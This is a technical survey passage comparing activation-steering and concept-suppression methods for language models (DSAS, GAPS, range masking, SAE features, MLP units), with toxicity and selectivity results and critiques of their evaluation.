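*Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering* (DSAS; Ferrando de las Morenas, Suau and colleagues, 2026) varies the strength of the push for each token instead of switching it on or off. It trains a logistic classifier for each layer and uses the classifier's output, a probability between 0 and 1, as the gate. A token with a 0.9 probability of being toxic gets 90% of the full push. The classifier separates source texts from a third set of neutral control texts, which steering should leave unchanged. For toxicity, the control texts can be of the same kind as the target texts. But if the target texts are refusals, ordinary sentences belong to neither the source nor the target set, so a classifier trained only on those two sets would have no examples of what to leave unchanged.

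The classifier learns from 32 texts of each kind. Each hidden state has thousands of coordinates, so with so few texts the classifier could separate the two sets perfectly by fitting noise. To reduce this risk, Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues first reduce each hidden state to five numbers by principal component analysis. They train the classifier on the average hidden state of each text, because nobody has labelled which tokens are toxic, and then apply it to single tokens.

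They compared methods under the same limits as Fereidouni and colleagues, which allowed perplexity to rise by at most 5% and MMLU to fall by at most 3%. The figures are the percentages of output that were toxic on the Thoroughly Engineered Toxicity dataset.

| Method | Qwen 2.5 1.5B | Gemma 2 2B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 25.50 | 18.53 | 29.39 |
| Steering vector at every token | 13.67 | 4.51 | 14.19 |
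| Steering vector with DSAS | 8.64 | 3.48 | 9.79 |
| LinEAS at every token | 9.78 | 6.50 | 15.57 |
| LinEAS with DSAS | 3.98 | 2.26 | 12.80 |
| CAST | 11.46 | 14.07 | 11.13 |

Adding DSAS helped in every case, but CAST's results were much less consistent. On Gemma 2 2B, CAST did far worse than an ungated steering vector, while on Qwen 2.5 7B it beat LinEAS with DSAS. When a DSAS classifier has learned nothing, its output stays near 0.5, so DSAS steers every token at about half strength. A CAST gate that has learned nothing can instead switch steering fully on or off for a whole class of prompts.

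### Deciding neuron by neuron

CAST and DSAS still apply the whole dense vector whenever their gates are open. GAPS adds a gate for each neuron. The gate's static half, the separability test, drops neurons whose AUROC could be due to chance. Its dynamic half steers a neuron only if the neuron's activation at the current token is more likely under the source examples than under the target examples.

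Fereidouni and colleagues assume that a neuron's activations on source examples follow a normal distribution with mean μₛ and standard deviation σₛ, and those on target examples one with mean μₜ and standard deviation σₜ. If both kinds of text are equally common, Bayes' rule gives

p(source | z) = N(z; μₛ, σₛ²) / [N(z; μₛ, σₛ²) + N(z; μₜ, σₜ²)]

where N(z; μ, σ²) is the height of the normal curve at z. The gate opens when this probability is above ½. The full update for neuron i is

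zᵢ ← zᵢ + α · g · sᵢ · pᵢ · vᵢ

where g is the token gate from CAST or DSAS, sᵢ is 1 if the neuron passes the separability test and 0 otherwise, and pᵢ is 1 if the dynamic gate is open and 0 otherwise.

If a neuron has a source distribution of N(1.0, 0.5²) and a target distribution of N(0.2, 0.5²), the two curves cross at 0.6, halfway between the means, because the standard deviations are equal. GAPS steers an activation of 0.9, which has a 72% probability of coming from the source distribution, but leaves an activation of 0.4 unchanged because its probability is only 35%.

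Fereidouni and colleagues compared the dynamic gate with a simpler rule based on the activation ranges in *Neurons Speak in Ranges* (2025), which steers a neuron whenever its activation is within 2.5 standard deviations of the source mean. In the example, that range runs from −0.25 to 2.25, so the rule steers the neuron at both 0.9 and 0.4. It would steer about 82% of activations from the target distribution, compared with 21% for the dynamic gate. But the dynamic gate misses 21% of activations from the source distribution, compared with about 1% for the range rule.

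The dynamic gate is much less accurate for weak detectors. In the toxicity tests, a neuron can pass the separability test when its two means are only 0.14 standard deviations apart. For such a neuron, the gate opens for about 53% of source activations and 47% of target activations, which is little better than chance. The static test therefore complements the dynamic gate by removing neurons for which the gate would be even closer to chance.

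When the standard deviations are unequal, steering can push a neuron's activation in the wrong direction. Suppose the source distribution in the example were wider, N(1.0, 1.0²). An activation of −1.5 would then be more likely under the source distribution, because extreme values are more common there. The gate would open, and the steering vector, which points from 1.0 down to 0.2, would push the activation further below both means. Such values are rare in this example, but a large α would make the error large whenever one occurred.

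The gate also turns steering on or off without adjusting its strength. With α = 1, the shift in the original example is −0.8, so an activation of 0.61 drops to −0.19 while one of 0.59 is unchanged. Multiplying the shift by the probability itself, as DSAS does for whole tokens, would avoid this jump.

GAPS assumes that source and target texts are equally common, so the gate opens too often when most text is harmless. If only one text in ten were toxic, the boundary in the example would move from 0.6 to about 1.29, and GAPS would no longer steer an activation of 0.9. Fereidouni and colleagues acknowledge the assumption and leave other proportions to future work. The token gate reduces the problem, because tokens that open it are more likely than average to be toxic.

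### GAPS in eight settings

Fereidouni and colleagues tested GAPS in eight settings, combining two models, two token gates and two tasks. Each figure below is the best result from any steering strength that stayed within the budget for perplexity and MMLU. Without steering, toxicity is 6.52% for Gemma-3 and 6.42% for Qwen-3. The concept scores are percentages of the unsteered level. Lower figures are better throughout.

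| Setting | Token gate only | + static gate | + range rule | + dynamic gate | + static and dynamic (GAPS) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity, Gemma-3, CAST | 3.70 | 2.78 | 4.52 | 3.06 | 2.14 |
| Toxicity, Gemma-3, DSAS | 3.52 | 2.06 | 3.80 | 1.26 | 0.48 |
| Toxicity, Qwen-3, CAST | 3.56 | 3.20 | 2.52 | 2.16 | 2.12 |
| Toxicity, Qwen-3, DSAS | 4.06 | 3.18 | 2.60 | 1.86 | 2.32 |
| Concepts, Gemma-3, CAST | 64.66 | 69.88 | 61.82 | 46.36 | 49.45 |
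| Concepts, Gemma-3, DSAS | 67.96 | 71.28 | 75.76 | 56.20 | 53.05 |
| Concepts, Qwen-3, CAST | 66.78 | 62.36 | 70.55 | 61.83 | 61.35 |
| Concepts, Qwen-3, DSAS | 66.38 | 63.94 | 67.20 | 60.36 | 59.24 |

GAPS improved on the token gate in all eight settings. Most of the gain comes from the dynamic gate, which beat the static gate in seven settings and the range rule in all eight. The range rule gave worse results than the token gate alone in five settings.

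The static gate does not always help. It worsened concept removal on Gemma-3 when used alone, and it hurt results in two of the eight settings when added to the dynamic gate: concept removal on Gemma-3 with CAST (from 46.36% to 49.45%) and toxicity on Qwen-3 with DSAS (from 1.86% to 2.32%). The toxicity increase may be due to chance, since it is only 23 more toxic continuations out of 5,000. "Usually useful" would be more accurate than Fereidouni and colleagues' description of the gate as "a consistently useful, essentially free complement".

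The largest gain was in reducing toxicity on Gemma-3 with DSAS, where the rate fell from 3.52% with DSAS alone to 0.48% with both gates (176 toxic continuations to 24). Fereidouni and colleagues chose the static gate's threshold in this same setting, which slightly favours the result. But even with the worst threshold they tried, both gates together did better than the dynamic gate alone, so the benefit of combining them does not depend on the choice. It doesn't depend much on the limits for perplexity and MMLU either, since the rate averaged 0.57% over 15 pairs of limits.

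The dynamic gate picks out activations that look toxic, but it also changes which neurons are pushed from token to token, which keeps the total change smaller. A control gate that opened for a random half of the neurons at each token would show how much of the benefit comes just from varying the neurons and making a smaller change.

Fereidouni and colleagues got all their main results by steering the residual stream at layer 15. When they repeated the toxicity tests at layer 18, the methods ranked in the same order. Layer 18 is close to layer 15, so this is weak evidence about early or late layers. They did not test gates at several layers at once.

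The budget favors any method with a token gate. Wikipedia sentences and exam questions are almost never toxic, so a good token gate stays nearly shut on them, and α can be very large without affecting perplexity or MMLU. The damage from a large α would appear in the replies to toxic prompts, where the gate is open. Fereidouni and colleagues check whether those replies are toxic but not whether they are coherent, and a toxicity classifier would probably rate harmless nonsense as non-toxic. Asking human raters to compare the replies, as Suau and colleagues did for AurA, would show whether GAPS still produces readable text at its lowest toxicity rates.

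## Neurons shared between concepts, and sparse features as an alternative

Even when a gate picks the right token and the right neuron, steering can do harm because the neuron may also respond to other concepts. Researchers call a neuron polysemantic if it responds to several unrelated concepts, and superposition makes such neurons common. Suppose one neuron raises the probability of both insults and medical terms. Halving its activation makes the model less likely to write either, so its answers about symptoms may get worse. Steering a small set of neurons affects fewer shared ones, but each neuron usually needs a larger shift, which disturbs its other concepts more.

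The most influential neurons may also be the most widely shared. *Signal in the Noise* (2025) counts how many features each neuron is strongly connected to. More than a third of the connected neurons had only one or two features, while a few had more than 500. Neurons with more features generally affected the output more, so attribution scores, which rank neurons by the size of their effect, could favour neurons with many side effects. Masking the neurons with the most features had less effect than masking neurons with fewer features, but amplifying them often had a far larger effect. Zeroing a set of neurons is therefore a poor test of the harm that amplifying them could do.

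This kind of damage can have little effect on perplexity, because perplexity averages over all tokens. Suppose steering cuts the probability of the correct token to about a seventh, but only in medical passages, which make up one token in a thousand. This adds 2 to the negative log-probability of those tokens and 0.002 to the average, so a perplexity of 16.06 rises to 16.09. The 5% limit on perplexity in the GAPS experiments would allow the same damage on about 2.4% of all tokens.

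### Activation ranges within a neuron

Two concepts that share a neuron may activate it at different levels. If so, an intervention can suppress one concept and spare the other by acting only at the first concept's levels. Haider and colleagues use this idea in NeuronLens, introduced in *Neurons Speak in Ranges*. As in the range rule tested with GAPS, a concept's range extends 2.5 standard deviations (σ) either side of the neuron's mean activation (μ) for that concept. This width assumes a normal distribution, which seems reasonable because a single concept's activations were close to normally distributed in at least 91% of Llama 3.2 3B's neurons.

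Haider and colleagues treat each coordinate of the hidden state at the second-to-last layer as a neuron. For each concept, they select the neurons with the highest average absolute activation, taking the top 30% in Llama and the top 50% in GPT-2. They then compare two interventions. Neuron masking sets the selected neurons to zero on every text, while range masking sets a neuron to zero only when its activation is within the concept's range.

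They tested both on classification tasks, trying to make the model fail on one class and still recognise the others. AG News has four news topics, Emotions has six emotions, and DBpedia has 14 kinds of encyclopedia article. The table gives the accuracy lost, in percentage points.

| Model and test set | Target class, neuron masking | Target class, range masking | Other classes, neuron masking | Other classes, range masking |
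|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, AG News | 87.1 | 84.9 | 15.5 | 6.3 |
| GPT-2, Emotions | 73.5 | 73.7 | 10.3 | 4.4 |
| GPT-2, DBpedia | 81.0 | 78.2 | 15.4 | 1.5 |
| Llama, AG News | 93.4 | 93.5 | 66.0 | 48.4 |
| Llama, Emotions | 79.5 | 79.7 | 69.6 | 59.4 |
| Llama, DBpedia | 99.2 | 98.6 | 91.2 | 66.3 |

Range masking suppressed the target class about as well as neuron masking, and the other classes lost 6 to 25 points less. In GPT-2 little interference remained, although on AG News the model's confidence in the other classes fell more with range masking (22.3 points) than with neuron masking (16.3 points). In Llama the other classes still lost about half their accuracy or more.

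Llama's general scores barely reflect this damage. With range masking on DBpedia, accuracy on the other 13 classes fell from 100% to about 34%, but perplexity rose only from 7.0 to 7.9, and MMLU accuracy was 53.5%, compared with 53% for the unmodified model. Neuron masking left accuracy on those classes at about 9% but lowered MMLU by only about two points. Checking whether suppressing one concept has harmed related concepts therefore requires testing those concepts directly.

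In GPT-2, the top 30% of neurons for positive film reviews and the top 30% for negative ones overlapped by more than 60%, whereas two random selections of that size would share about 30%. These sets are far larger than the ones DSI or AUSteer use, and ranking by average activation probably increases the overlap, because it favours neurons that are active on every text. Ranking by AUROC would probably select fewer shared neurons.

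### Where the ranges overlap

Range masking can separate two concepts only if their activation ranges are far apart. Suppose a neuron's activations have the same standard deviation for both concepts. If the means are one standard deviation apart, the first concept's range contains 93% of the activations for the second. At two standard deviations, it still contains 69%, even though the neuron is a good detector, with an AUROC of 0.92. The share falls to 7% only when the means are four standard deviations apart.

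Haider and colleagues measured the overlap for every pair of concepts. In Llama, the overlap exceeded 75% for 24% of pairs on DBpedia, 28% on AG News and 42% on Emotions. The benefit of range masking for the other classes fell from 24.9 points on DBpedia to 17.6 on AG News and 10.2 on Emotions. GPT-2 shows the same order across the three test sets, which suggests that overlap limits the method.

A narrower range would spare more of the other concepts but suppress the target less. On AG News with GPT-2, suppression of the target improved until the range reached about 2.4 standard deviations on either side of the mean, and harm to the other classes began to grow after about 2.7. Haider and colleagues intervene late in the model because concepts overlap heavily in GPT-2's early layers and start to separate around layers 5 and 6 of 12.

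A weaker intervention within the range also helps. Haider and colleagues' "adaptive dampening" multiplies an in-range activation x by |x − μ|/(5σ), which sets it to zero at the concept's mean μ and halves it at the edge of the range. For one DBpedia class, this method reduced accuracy on the other classes by 21.5 points, compared with 55.1 when in-range activations were replaced by a fixed average. They also tried applying an ordinary steering vector only to neurons in the target concept's range. This removed the concept about as well as steering every neuron and raised perplexity much less. In the GAPS experiments, however, a similar range rule often did worse than a token gate alone.

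### Whether SAE features separate concepts better

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) are designed to provide units that overlap less, as an alternative to dividing each neuron into ranges. Fereidouni, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation*, tested whether they do so on Gemma 2 2B and DeepSeek-R1, using published SAEs and five labelled datasets. Three were the ones used for NeuronLens, and the other two label words by part of speech or by type of name.

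They score each neuron or feature by how different its activation distributions are across k concepts. If f₁ to fₖ are the distributions, M is their average and H is entropy (a measure of how spread out a distribution is), the score is

D = √{[H(M) − (H(f₁) + … + H(fₖ))/k] / log₂k}

The quantity in square brackets is the Jensen–Shannon divergence. D is 0 when all the distributions are identical and 1 when they don't overlap. Suppose a neuron is either "high" or "low", and is high on 90% of texts about football and 10% of texts about cooking. The average distribution is half high and half low, with an entropy of 1 bit, and each separate distribution has an entropy of 0.47 bits. D is therefore √(1 − 0.47) = √0.53, or 0.73. If the percentages were 60% and 40%, D would be 0.17.

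In Gemma, the score averaged over the five datasets was 0.35 for coordinates of the hidden state, 0.56 for an SAE with about 16,000 features and 0.61 for one with about 65,000. Some of this increase may be an artefact of features that are rarely active. Fereidouni and colleagues give a score of 1 to any unit whose activations all come from one concept, so a feature active on a single text would count as perfectly separated. A larger dictionary is likely to contain more such features. Recalculating the scores with shuffled concept labels would show how much of the increase comes from rarity.

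The features are also far from perfectly specialised. About 18% of the most active features in the smaller SAE were the same for all four parts of speech, compared with about 38% of the most active neurons. In *Neurons Speak in Ranges*, Haider and colleagues found that applying range masking to Gemma's SAE features harmed other concepts less than masking the whole features did. This also suggests that some features represent more than one concept, since masking a whole feature that represented only one would do little harm to others.

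### Suppressing a concept with neurons or features

A better test is whether suppressing a concept through SAE features does less harm to other concepts. Fereidouni and colleagues compared full masking, AurA, range masking, adaptive dampening and a new method, Attenuation via Posterior Probabilities (APP). APP estimates the probability p that an activation x came from the target concept rather than one of the others, and replaces x with

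(1 − p)·x

when x is within 2.5 standard deviations of the target's mean. An activation of 2.0 with a 60% probability of coming from the target concept becomes 0.8. GAPS uses the same kind of probability, but only to decide whether to apply a shift.

They measured selectivity as the accuracy lost on the target concept minus the average accuracy lost on the other concepts. The table averages the Gemma results over the five datasets. Each cell gives selectivity in percentage points, followed by the rise in perplexity.

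| Method | Hidden-state coordinates | SAE with 65,000 features, about 93 active | SAE with 16,000 features, about 285 active |
|---|---|---|---|
| APP | 16 / +0.28 | 41 / +0.18 | 38 / +0.51 |
| AurA | 6 / +1.98 | 44 / +0.42 | 37 / +0.99 |
| Range masking | 11 / +1.35 | 31 / +0.52 | 23 / +1.30 |
| Adaptive dampening | 9 / +0.71 | 32 / +0.34 | 25 / +0.90 |
| Full masking | 11 / +18.35 | 28 / +3.78 | 12 / +9.69 |

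Suppressing SAE features was much more selective than suppressing neurons, especially with APP and AurA. Fereidouni and colleagues compared features from four SAEs with neurons on each dataset, measuring both accuracy and the model's confidence. The features did better in 38 of 40 comparisons under APP and all 40 under AurA, but in only 19 under full masking.

The side effects on general text are less consistent. With AurA, perplexity rose less for SAE features than for neurons in all 20 comparisons, but with APP this happened in only 6 of 20, and the SAE in the last column raised perplexity almost twice as much as the neurons did. Changing the method can matter more than switching from neurons to SAE features. For neurons, replacing full masking with APP reduced the rise in perplexity from 18.35 to 0.28 and improved selectivity.

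Low selectivity can mean that an intervention damaged every concept or that it barely affected any of them, so AurA's 6 points on neurons are hard to interpret without the separate losses. APP and AurA have an advantage over range masking because they use activations from the other concepts that the test checks. They could do more harm to concepts missing from the labelled data.

The separability score predicted selectivity fairly well, with a correlation of 0.77 for the four partial methods and 0.66 for full masking, but these correlations pool neurons and SAE features. SAE features score higher on both measures, so the difference between neurons and SAE features could account for much of the correlation even if separability predicted little within either group.

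### Choosing which features to keep

A dictionary of features still requires a way to choose among them. SDCV builds a steering vector from the SAE features that best separate examples with the concept from examples without it, which improved steering success by 4–16%. Like ranking neurons by AUROC, this selection ignores each feature's effect on the output. CB-SAE also considers that effect, since it prunes features that are hard to steer with as well as those that are hard to interpret.

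### MLP units as a cheaper alternative

Arora and colleagues question whether a dictionary is needed. They argue that earlier comparisons overstated the advantage of SAEs by treating coordinates of the MLP's output, rather than its hidden units, as the neurons. In their subject–verb agreement test, MLP units matched SAE features only with LRP, and fell slightly short with integrated gradients. In Gemma 2 2B and 9B, MLP units came close to SAE features, and a larger dictionary did not noticeably reduce the number of features needed.

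These results are compatible with the suppression experiment, in which Fereidouni and colleagues compared SAE features with coordinates of the hidden state. Arora and colleagues found those coordinates to be a much less sparse basis than MLP units, so the SAE features outperformed a weak kind of neuron. But the agreement test did not involve suppressing a concept, so repeating the suppression experiment on MLP units would be a more direct comparison.

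Arora and colleagues show that a few MLP units can steer an answer. They asked Llama 3.1 8B Instruct for the capital of the state containing Dallas, which requires working out that Dallas is in Texas and that the capital of Texas is Austin. They found 257 influential units, picked out 23 with meaningful descriptions, and sorted these into six groups, including "Texas" and "say a capital". Rescaling the activations of any group except "state" changed the model's top answer. Suppressing the "Texas" group, for example, made the model name the capital of a different state. Across 50 similar questions, rescaling one "say a capital" unit switched the top answer from the capital to the state in most cases. They did not test how rescaling affected unrelated text.

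MLP units are already part of the model, so unlike SAEs, they need no extra training. An SAE with 65,000 features for one layer of Gemma 2 2B has about 300 million weights, more than a tenth as many as the model itself. Researchers can use published SAEs for some models, but a new model generally needs its own. Training can also produce dead or duplicate features, miss others, and give different results from different initial weights.

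SAEs also have a reconstruction error, e, the part of the hidden state that the features fail to capture:

h = W₂c + b₂ + e

Replacing h with the SAE's output discards e, which can damage the model even if no feature is changed. Adding only the change W₂(c′ − c) to h, where c′ holds the edited feature activations, preserves e. But editing features cannot remove any part of the concept that is in e. MLP units have no such error because they are part of the model's own computation.

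It is less clear whether neurons or SAE features are easier to interpret. An SAE can split a concept such as "football" into separate features for match reports and player transfers, so suppressing one leaves the other. A specific feature can also absorb part of a general one. A "bird" feature may stay inactive on "sparrow" because a more specific feature covers it, so suppressing "bird" would leave that feature active.

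MLP units can be just as confusing. One unit that Arora and colleagues found important for verb agreement activates negatively on plural subjects in English, which fits the task, but positively on what seem to be Spanish and Portuguese verbs meaning "to be able to". They describe positive and negative activations separately, which helps for the same reason that NeuronLens's ranges do. But they acknowledge that a reasonably complete set still has too many units for a person to interpret easily. The 23 units in the Dallas example are less than a tenth of the 257 they found.

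For a model without a published SAE, MLP units are the sensible place to start. If a good SAE is available and concepts close to the target must be preserved, the suppression experiment supports using SAE features, provided the intervention weakens them selectively instead of switching them off. A safety behaviour that depends on only a few MLP units or SAE features is easier to monitor and protect, but also easier to tamper with.
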